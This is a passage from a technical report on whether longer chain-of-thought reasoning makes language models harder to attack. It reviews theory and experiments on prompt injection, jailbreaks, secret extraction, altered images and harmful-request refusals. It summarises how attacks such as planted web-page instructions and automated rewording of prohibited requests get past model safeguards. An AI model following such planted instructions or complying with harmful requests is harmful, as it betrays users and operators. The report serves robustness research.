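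A chain of thought removes the difficulty because each running parity depends only on one new bit and the previous token. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant, while that of the whole computation grows with $n$. Hahn and Rofin prove this for every finite automaton, and found that sharpness stayed low on strings of about 300 bits when the model wrote running parities. In the encoded permutation task, each step depends on four tokens: three copies of a permutation and the previous product.

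These theorems concern very long inputs, and it is uncertain how well they apply at ordinary lengths. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, a transformer has some long inputs on which no single change to the input matters. This predicts that transformers cannot learn even to copy the first bit, but they learn it easily at practical lengths.

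Models without a chain favour insensitive functions, but this does not necessarily make them robust. In the permutation task, that preference leads them to the leading label. It can also hinder learning when inputs are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers learning a function from randomly corrupted inputs paired with the original labels. They did well on several common functions but generally failed on random functions of a few bits. The best rule for predicting labels from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, and the models learned that rule instead.

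### Constant near the data and still hard to compute

A classifier can be smooth near the data and still be as hard to compute as parity, even though flipping any single bit changes parity, if the input is encoded redundantly. For example, a classifier could compute the parity of 333 bits, each written three times and decoded by majority vote. On a correctly encoded input, none of the 999 possible single-bit flips changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 0, but the classifier still has to combine all 333 bits. Its average sensitivity over all 999-bit strings is about 500, but almost none of those strings is a correct encoding, so this average is irrelevant to adversarial loss.

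The formula of Yang and colleagues makes the same point for permutation products. In the encoded task, let distance be the number of changed tokens, and let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be the correctly encoded inputs with labels 0 and 1. Two inputs with different labels differ in at least four tokens, namely the leading label and all three copies of some permutation. So $r = 2$, and the smooth robust classifier is the sign of

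$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X_0) - \text{dist}(x, X_1)}{4}.$$

Changing one token moves $f$ by at most ½, and on correctly encoded inputs $f$ is at least 1 or at most −1, so a single change can't alter its sign. But $f$ is hard to compute, because we could use it to find the label of any list. Given a list, we can write each permutation three times and put a 0 in front. If the list's true label is 0, this input is correctly encoded and $f = -1$. If the true label is 1, the nearest input in $X_1$ is one change away and the nearest in $X_0$ is three changes away, so $f = ½$. Under the earlier assumption about random lists, no transformer without a chain of thought can find the label of every list, so none can compute $f$.

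Li, Jin and colleagues raise a similar objection to Yang and colleagues' conclusion. Their version of the distance formula also always gives a smooth robust classifier for separated classes, but they show that a network may need exponentially many parameters to compute one. A robust classifier can also be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that, for any given number of examples, there is a family of tasks in which every task has a perfectly robust classifier, but on which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack.

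The argument requires redundancy in the input. Photographs and ordinary prose have plenty, but an arithmetic problem has very little. Changing a digit in "17 × 24" changes the correct answer, so a model should change its answer too. For such inputs, robustness only makes sense for changes that preserve the correct answer, such as rewording the question.

### How a perturbation travels along a chain

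So a function can be robust even if it takes many steps to compute. The steps themselves might still amplify a disturbance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model a chain as a repeated update of a vector $h$, starting from $h_0 = 0$:

$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x).$$

The input $x$ is available at every step. They assume that a change in the previous state affects the next one by a factor of at most $\gamma$, and a change in the input by a factor of at most $C$. If the adversary moves the input by a distance $\delta$, the resulting error $e_k$ in the state obeys

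$$e_k \le \gamma e_{k-1} + C\delta, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Each step passes on part of the old error and adds a new one, because the model reads the altered input again. After $K$ steps the total is

$$e_K \le C\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}\,\delta.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the bound on the error grows as follows:

| Steps | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
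| 100 | 10.0 | 138,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ |

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the error bound levels off at $C\delta/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. If an output change of up to $R$ is acceptable, a chain of any length with $\gamma < 1$ tolerates input changes of up to $R(1-\gamma)/C$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, that is a tenth of what a single step tolerates.

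Wang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their theorem, namely that more steps reduce the effect of a perturbation. They write the bound as

$$e_K \le \Big(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\Big)\delta,$$

where $A$ is the largest ratio of the error after one step to $\delta$. This expression falls as $K$ grows only if $A$ exceeds $C/(1-\gamma)$. But the first step starts from the same blank state with or without the perturbation, so $A$ is at most $C$. Under their own assumptions, then, the bound rises with the number of steps. Their other conclusion, that even an endless chain cannot remove the effect of a perturbation, is compatible with the formula, although an upper bound cannot prove it.

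Their experiments do show answers becoming steadier as chains get longer. They gave four language models the same questions with between 11 and 29 differently worded prompts, and measured disagreement between the answers from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). On competition mathematics, disagreement ranged from 0.475 for Llama 2 7B to 0.097 for Qwen3 8B. Across all models, it generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, then levelled off. The same happened when the prompt demanded a particular number of steps, up to 16. But better models tend to write longer chains, so the comparison partly reflects ability. The prompts also came from automatic methods for improving prompts, not from an adversary looking for the worst wording.

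Wang and colleagues also estimated $\gamma$ from these data by treating the upper bound as an equality. Their values were all below 1, ranging from 0.014 to 0.896. For Llama 3.1 8B alone, the estimates range from 0.014 to 0.476 depending on the questions, which makes it hard to regard $\gamma$ as a property of the model.

### Stability and memory

If $\gamma$ were well below 1 everywhere, the chain would add very little expressive power. Two chains that read the same input but start from different states would move closer together at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between them falls below 1% of the original after 44 steps. The state after 10,000 steps is therefore almost the same as the state after 44 steps from a blank start. A transformer with 44 times as many layers could compute that state without a chain, unless the answer depends on very small differences in the state.

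Chains that carry out long serial computations can't satisfy this assumption, because they must retain information from earlier steps. If two counters differ by 1 and both advance, they still differ by 1. Two different running products of permutations stay different when both are multiplied by the same permutation. In such computations, each step multiplies differences by a factor of exactly 1, so new noise accumulates unless the state is rounded. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) shows, in a linear approximation, that if every step adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the factor is $\rho$, the variance after $N$ steps is $\sigma^2(1 + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{2(N-1)})$, which equals $N\sigma^2$ when $\rho = 1$.

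Ordinary chains of thought avoid the problem by passing on tokens instead of unrounded vectors. Suppose a model writes whichever token has the highest score, and the running product 13452 scores 6 while the runner-up scores 2. A perturbation that shifts each score by less than 2 leaves the token unchanged, so the steps that read it inherit no error. If the two scores were 3.1 and 2.9, a shift of 0.2 could make the model write the wrong product, and later steps would inherit the full error. Writing a token erases small errors but keeps different states distinct, as digital electronics does with voltages, so no single factor $\gamma$ describes both effects.

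In the earlier example of the encoded permutation task, the majority vote discards the altered copy before the model writes its next product, so the error doesn't affect later steps. If the model could read only the altered copy, it would write 53124 instead of 43125, and the last step would multiply correctly but give the wrong label.

Long chains also give random errors more chances to occur. If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, it gets 1,000 steps in a row right only 37% of the time. It could write every product three times and take a majority vote at each step. If the errors were independent, this would cut the chance of failure from 63% to about 0.3%. But voting wouldn't help against an attack that causes the same error in all three copies.

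### Error growth in trained models

Each step of a real chain can read all the earlier ones, so an error has many routes to the answer. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, add up the effects of all these routes. Let $J_i^{(t)}$ be the largest factor by which step $t$ can magnify a small error in step $i$. The total amplification between these steps is

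$$\rho_i^{(t)} = J_i^{(t)} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{t-1} J_k^{(t)}\,\rho_i^{(k)}.$$

If every step passes on a fifth of the error from each earlier step, the error at step $m$ is $0.2 \times 1.2^{m-1}$ times the original error. By step 20 it could be 6.4 times its original size, even though no single link between steps magnifies it.

Li, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters to run graph algorithms on ten-node graphs. The models had a higher loss when they read their own earlier steps instead of correct ones. This extra loss grew quickly over one to six steps, and the upper bound on it grew similarly. The bound was about 8 times the actual extra loss for a Qwen model, but between 100,000 and a million times for the Llama and Gemma models. One likely reason the bounds are so loose is that the analysis replaces each written token with a weighted average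 of all possible tokens to take derivatives. This removes the rounding that can absorb small errors.

Training on chains that wrote out every step raised accuracy on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm from 53.3% to 73.1%, but lowered it on depth-first search from 71.4% to 54.6%. Training on a random selection of the steps cut the estimated amplification by a factor of 92 for Dijkstra's algorithm and 181 for Prim's, which connects all the nodes with the smallest total edge weight. But leaving out steps makes each remaining one harder, so an intermediate number of steps worked best on both algorithms. Li, Duan and colleagues combined random selection with training on low-precision weights and reached 76.2% on Dijkstra's algorithm and 74.4% on depth-first search.

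They also prove that some long chains are stable. In one of their tasks, a transformer learns to fit a linear function by gradient descent, writing a better estimate at each step. Every step moves the estimate closer to the same target, so earlier errors shrink and a longer chain gives a more accurate answer. This is the $\gamma < 1$ case of Wang and colleagues. Such chains suit problems that a model can solve by gradual improvement, but not those in which every intermediate result must stay unchanged until the end.

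Models that reason in ordinary language can sometimes repair a wrong step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who has five apples and buys three more. If someone alters the model's working so that the shopper buys seven and has 12, the model may continue with 12, correct the error by checking the question, or answer 8 as though the step hadn't been altered. Ignoring the altered step protects the answer, but it also suggests that the model didn't need that step. When a model needs the chain for computational depth, it can't ignore the intermediate results, so it can protect the answer only by checking them against the input.

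Studies disagree on how reliably models recover from errors in their reasoning steps. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors such as 15 for 1.5 into the first 100 tokens of a solution and found that models can recover. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models a correct conclusion as their first step and found that a minor change to it significantly lowered final accuracy. It concludes that earlier work overestimated self-correction. Checking a step is also easier in the apple problem than in a long list of permutations. In the apple problem, the model can compare the altered number directly with the question, but to confirm a running product from the input alone, it must multiply all the permutations up to that point again.

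## What experiments with longer reasoning show

Since early 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models become harder to attack when they write a longer chain of thought. Most experiments use reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before they answer. Nobody designed these experiments to test hypothesis (C), that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an accurate one. So for each gain in robustness, we have to ask whether the model needed the extra steps to compute the robust answer or could have computed it in a single pass.

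### More reasoning for o1

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks. In the simplest tasks, the prompt contained a block of text between two markers, an instruction to ignore the block, and an arithmetic problem such as 74 + 98. The adversary could write anything in the block except the closing marker, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or 7 times the correct answer.

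One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer blocks worked better, but at any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Another attack, which requires access to the model's weights, replaced the text with optimized vectors that match no real token. More reasoning helped against this attack on nearly every task, although attacks using a few vectors of unlimited size still succeeded almost every time.

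In a more realistic test, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page where the experimenters had planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 prohibited requests with 35 known ways of bypassing a model's safety training, and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when an automated attacker could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They blame ambiguity, which a longer chain can't resolve when OpenAI's policy leaves the question open. Rewording can remove the harmful intent, and a helpful answer may then no longer break the policy, even though the automatic grader still counts it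 as a failure.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They then tried the attacks that had worked at one level against the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

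More reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding an attack, but people still found attacks at every level of reasoning. Since adversarial loss counts any perturbation that would succeed, the success rate of a particular attack is only a lower bound on the loss.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model has to separate instructions from other text, a rule has to exist, the model has to know the rule, and it has to apply the rule to inputs unlike those it trained on. They think longer reasoning helps with the last condition.

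### How much computation the tasks need

To be perfectly robust on the arithmetic task, a model only has to find the closing marker, read the problem after it and look up the answer. Attention can find the marker in a few layers because the adversary can't write a second one, and there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to add. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore do the task however long the adversary's block is. The same is true for the four-digit numbers mentioned in some of the paper's captions, since TC0 circuits can add and multiply numbers of any length. So the gain from longer reasoning is not evidence that the robust function lies outside TC0.

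The web page task doesn't seem to need a long serial computation either. Zaremba and colleagues also used harder mathematics problems, some of which may well need one. But a model has to solve those problems whether or not anyone attacks it, so results on them can't show that robustness takes more depth than accuracy.

On some arithmetic tasks, extra reasoning helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to output 7 times the correct answer, the attack failed with very little reasoning, succeeded more often with a little more, and then succeeded less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that with very little reasoning, the model lacked the computation to follow the attacker's instruction. Because the model has to solve the problem and then multiply, the attacker's answer takes more work here than the correct one, which is the reverse of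 what hypothesis (C) describes.

A long chain also doesn't guarantee robustness. Attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of chains than on chains of median length, except at the lowest level of requested reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe these unusually long chains as unproductive loops. Harder inputs may produce both longer chains and more errors, so the correlation doesn't prove that length caused the failures.

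Their explanation for the gains is more consistent with a learning problem than with a lack of expressive power. The rule is already in the prompt and is simple enough to apply in one pass, but training hasn't taught the model to apply it reliably to strange inputs. A chain of thought can break the task into more familiar steps, such as noting where the block ends and restating the problem. Similarly, a one-layer transformer can compute hidden parity but learns it far more easily from worked steps.

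### Forced reasoning lengths

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of each chain directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a chain reached its limit, they ended it and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

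| Test | Model | Robust responses at 100 tokens | Robust responses at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore an instruction planted in a document | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| keep a secret contained in the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The prompts in the first two tests told the model what to do, for example not to follow any instructions in the document. Wu, Xiang and colleagues think longer chains helped because they gave the model more tokens in which to recognize and follow these directions. As in the arithmetic task, the rule itself needs little computation. Even the shortest chains had 100 tokens, which allows thousands of successive rounds of computation in a model with dozens of layers. The experiment compares long chains with short ones, so it can't show what a model gains from having a chain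 at all. Part of the difference may also come from interrupting a model trained to reason for much longer.

These results are based only on the final answer. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues counted forbidden content anywhere in the chain, robustness fell as chains got longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness dropped from about 90% to below 20% on planted instructions, and by about 60 points on keeping secrets. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 points.

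Simple probability explains the direction of this effect. If every token has a chance of at least $p$ of revealing something forbidden, a chain of $L$ tokens does so with probability at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ equal to 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Extending a chain can't remove forbidden content already in it, so robustness measured this way can only fall as the chain grows. How much the fall matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in a visible chain has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. But an attacker who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final output, and gains little if the chain merely mentions the instruction.

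Hiding the chain of thought doesn't remove every risk. A model that can call software tools while it reasons may do damage before it answers. In a simulation of such tools, the robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as the limit on its reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden chains, as participants in a public contest did with both o1 models.

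These losses arise because exposing the chain, or letting the model act during it, makes the intermediate tokens part of the output, so those tokens have to be safe too. None of the losses shows a limit on what the model can compute.

### Images and adversarial training

Longer reasoning has helped much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool image models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on this model, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

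McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which predicts that extra computation at answering time adds more robustness when the training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. If so, a model not trained on altered images would gain little from reasoning about them.

The test used three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a light form of it, and one had it throughout most of its training. Each model chose one of 30 labels for every Attack-Bard photograph, both directly and after a chain of thought.

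| Adversarial training | Original images, no chain | Original images, chain | Altered images, no chain | Altered images, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On altered images, the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning was statistically significant only for the two models with adversarial training. But the model without it still had a net gain of 13 images, compared with 19 and 22 for the others, so the difference between the models is less certain than the significance results suggest.

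The same figures can also be used to test hypothesis (C) more directly. If robust classification took more serial computation than accurate classification, a chain should help more on altered images than on the originals and so narrow the gap between them, but the gap did not narrow. It grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points for the model without adversarial training and stayed at 5.5 points with light training. With extensive training, there was almost no gap with or without a chain. The gap also grew for two much larger models without adversarial training, by 4.5 points for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.5 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chain made all these models better at classifying images in general, but their robustness came from adversarial training.

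A further test suggests why reasoning can't replace adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues had each version of LLaVA describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the description. The version without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust version described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. The extra reasoning helped once the description contained enough of the right information.

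Models that reason about the image themselves show a similar pattern. InternVL 3.5, one such model, gained little robustness from thousands of reasoning tokens until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained its image encoder. Given an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its chain of thought. The original model mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

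Some retrained encoders were an exception and gained little from longer reasoning. Their training had put more weight on robustness than on accuracy for ordinary images. McDonald and colleagues suggest that this training had already captured most of the possible gain. If they are right, training can sometimes provide the robustness that a chain of thought would otherwise add, which is hard to explain if robustness requires serial steps.

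### More tokens without more steps

In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues improved robustness without any chain of thought. An attacker with access to the weights altered an image in up to 100 small steps until the model gave a wrong answer, chosen by the attacker, about an object's shape, color or texture. As a defence, the researchers prompted the model to trust a written description over the image, and repeated a correct description up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed at a large perturbation radius.

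| Adversarial training | No description | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The model processes the repeated text in parallel, so the extra copies add no serial steps. The same is true of blank tokens, which leave a fixed-depth transformer in TC0. The defence still more than doubled the number of steps an attack needed against the most robust model.

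Most of this gain came from the first copy, which gives the model new information. Repeating it added a gain only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The experiment also measures how hard an attack is to find, and a model can have a high adversarial loss even when attacks are hard to find. The experiment does show that extra computation differs from extra serial depth, although studies of "inference-time compute" often vary the two together.

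RICH fits hypotheses (A) and (B) better than (C). It predicts that robustness depends on the data a model was trained on, and changing that data can make the same reasoning useful. Under (C), the size of the gain should depend on how much serial computation the task needs, which McDonald and colleagues didn't vary.

### Refusals that precede the reasoning

Longer reasoning has helped least with harmful requests, perhaps partly because models rarely use the chain to decide whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a model's final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal vector at the first token of the chain. Its accuracy, averaged over refusals and other answers, was between 76% and 88%. The text of the first token was almost no help in predicting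 refusals, so the information was in the vector.

Ri and colleagues then cut chains short and sampled several final answers from each. After 20% of a chain, the answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. The researchers also sampled 32 answers with a chain and 32 without for each prompt. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it differed, the chain made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the models complied more often with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

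A single pass therefore computes most of what determines these decisions, even though a chain of thought is available. This doesn't show what a good decision would require, because the linear classifier predicts the model's own answer, which is often wrong. Qwen3-8B, for example, complied with about 87% of the harmful prompts in the test.

Some passages in the chains looked like deliberation, with the text shifting from refusing towards complying or the reverse. About three quarters of these shifts came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. Among the few shifts that significantly changed the outcome, 87% to 98% moved it in the direction the text suggested. Chains can evidently influence the decision, but with current training they seldom do.

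### Requests that a model has to piece together

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the amount of serial computation. The researchers presented each of 100 harmful requests in four ways. In one version, the full request appeared in the text. In the others, the model had to combine two pieces, follow a chain of three, or infer a missing idea from two pieces before combining it with two more. The final question was neutral, so the harmful aim became clear only when the model put the pieces together. A response counted as safe unless it fulfilled the original request.

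Across 15 models, all responses were safe when the request was explicit and there was no surrounding text. When the models had to combine pieces, the average fell to 60%, 54% and 52% for the three structures. More reasoning helped considerably. For GPT-oss-120b, Fu and colleagues report these averages over the three structures:

| Reasoning effort | Safe responses, no surrounding text | Safe responses, 64,000 tokens of text |
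|---|---|---|
| low | 72% | 12% |
| medium | 91% | 40% |
| high | 92% | 63% |

At low effort, performance was worse on the more demanding structures, and it improved more there with extra reasoning. This resembles what hypothesis (C) predicts, but no request had more than four pieces, and combining so few pieces does not need a depth that grows with input length.

The failures also don't seem to come from an inability to combine the pieces. GPT-oss-20b correctly reconstructed harmless requests, split up in the same ways, between 95% and 100% of the time. A response counted as unsafe only if it fulfilled the harmful request, which a model could hardly do without working out what the request was. When GPT-oss-20b reasoned with low effort over 16,000 tokens of text, only 7% of its responses were safe, and in 73% of cases it complied without recognizing the harm. With high effort, it complied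 without recognizing the harm in 13% of cases. Fu and colleagues think better recognition of harmful intent explains part of the improvement, though they note that reading the chains can't show whether it is the only reason.

Serial steps may still help by letting a model work out the full request before it decides whether to comply. A model that answers immediately might do this work only while writing its response, when it has already begun to comply. Extra steps could help in this way even if a single pass could compute everything the decision requires.

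### Newer models with and without thinking

Laboratories now publish larger tests of planted instructions, in which attackers adapt to the models' behaviour. In July 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 5 compared several models with and without "extended thinking", Anthropic's name for a chain of thought before the model acts. The percentages below give the share of attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

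| Setting | Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| coding | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| coding | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| operating a computer | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| operating a computer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| operating a computer | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| browsing the web | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
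| browsing the web | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| browsing the web | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five. It reduced the rate most for Claude Sonnet 5 operating a computer, by a factor of 2.7. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the rate by a factor of 4 to 43, depending on the setting and on whether the model used thinking. Some of the small differences are probably noise, since the computer tests used only 14 scenarios and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of them, with or without thinking.

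For coding, the attacker had trained on earlier models and reused its methods on the newer ones, which may make the newer models look more robust than they are. Even so, robustness without thinking improved greatly in one generation. Opus 5's robustness on these tests didn't depend on writing a chain of thought before acting.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also attributes that model's greater robustness to new training methods. In a separate account of the release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't separate the effects of training from those of architecture. Astra uses recurrent depth, which seems to resemble running the same layers in a loop, so a single pass might involve more serial computation than in earlier models.

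### What a defender of hypothesis (C) can answer

A defender of (C) can fairly object that almost none of these tasks was a suitable test. If a task can be answered robustly with a lookup or a simple rule, an experiment on it can't reveal a need for depth. The results count against (C) as an explanation of current failures on these tasks, but they don't show that robust classification is always shallow.

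Another reply is that a real model may have too few layers for a task even if the task is in TC0. Membership in TC0 means that some fixed depth is enough, but a model has a limited number of layers and must use them to interpret the text, find the relevant instruction, notice that something is wrong and prepare an answer. A chain of thought could provide the missing depth. The results of Fu and colleagues are compatible with this, because reasoning effort helped most when the model had more pieces to combine. They suggest that reconstructing a request and recognizing its harm may draw on the same limited amount of reasoning.

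The comparisons with and without thinking also don't fully isolate the effect of serial depth. A model that operates a computer without thinking first still writes commands and reads their results, and each token or result can carry information to the next step. It therefore has far more serial depth than a classifier that gives a single label. Thinking might have had little effect in Anthropic's tests only because both versions had enough depth.

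RICH doesn't strictly contradict (C), because a robust image encoder might be necessary to preserve the right information, and a long computation might then be necessary to use it. But in the LLaVA experiment, the chain of thought improved accuracy on original images about as much as on altered ones, even for the most robust model. The chain therefore seems to help with the ordinary task rather than meet an additional requirement of robustness.

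These replies leave (C) possible, but they don't make the observed gains evidence for it. The practical version, in which a model has too few layers for a task within TC0, seems more plausible for today's systems than the claim that their robust answers lie outside TC0. Neither version has been tested directly.

### An experiment that would isolate depth

A direct test needs a task whose serial depth the experimenter can control. The encoded permutation task from earlier in the report, with its leading label and three copies of each permutation, would work. A one-token adversary can make only about 36,000 different changes to a list of 100 permutations, so the experimenter can try all of them on each test input and compute the exact adversarial loss on those inputs.

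The control task should look like the permutation task but need little depth. It could replace the 120 permutations with the numbers 0 to 119, with the goal of determining whether the sum of the input numbers modulo 120 is below 60. The input would have the same length, number of symbols, repetition and leading label, and the running totals would form an equally long chain. But the order of addition doesn't matter, and a TC0 circuit can compute the total.

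The models then have to differ in depth while doing about the same amount of computation. A list of 100 permutations takes 301 input tokens, and the chain and answer add another 101. A three-layer model with a chain therefore uses about as much computation as a four-layer model that answers at once, ignoring the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text.

| Model | Layers | Tokens processed | Successive rounds | Prediction on permutations if depth is the obstacle |
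|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers at once | 4 | 301 | 4 | not robust |
| receives 101 blank tokens | 3 | 402 | 3 | not robust |
| writes the running products | 3 | 402 | about 300 | robust |
| answers at once, at four times the cost | 16 | 301 | 16 | robust |

The last model is used to test whether extra layers can replace the written steps. In experiments by He and colleagues, models with eight layers could track a list of this length but models with four could not, so sixteen layers should be enough even if the majority vote uses some of them. A looped model could provide the same depth without additional weights.

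A single pass can compute the sums, so if depth is the obstacle, all four models should be able to become robust on them. If the models without a chain still fail, the obstacle is probably learning. This could happen, since Qwen3 models without a chain did just as badly on sums modulo 60 as on permutations.

A fair comparison requires training the models as similarly as possible. Every model should train on attacked inputs, because otherwise it could succeed by copying the leading label. Models without a chain should also receive the intermediate results as training targets, as in the control group of Li and colleagues, so that models with a chain don't benefit merely from extra information. The experimenter should then vary the list length, the number of layers and the number of training examples separately. If depth is the limit, adding layers should increase the list length at which the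 model fails, while adding data should not. The opposite should happen if the model has too few examples.

Testing the models with the leading label intact would also be useful. All of them should then be accurate, including those that fail under attack. Without this check, a failure might only show that the task was too hard for the model even without an attack.

Existing studies each contain part of this design:

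| Study | Attack | Controlled serial depth | Extra tokens without extra steps | Number of layers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | no | yes, lists of different lengths | yes, filler in place of the chain | yes |
| Fu and colleagues | yes | partly, two to four pieces | no | no |
| McDonald and colleagues | yes | no | partly, repeated descriptions | no |

The work of He and colleagues has the closest controls. It would need only a leading label, two more copies of each permutation and an adversary. Experimenters can't add layers to a finished commercial model, but they could give it the same lists and compare its own chain of thought with filler of equal length. Testing lists of different lengths would show whether any advantage of the chain grows with the number of dependent steps, and testing the modular sums would show whether that growth is related to depth.
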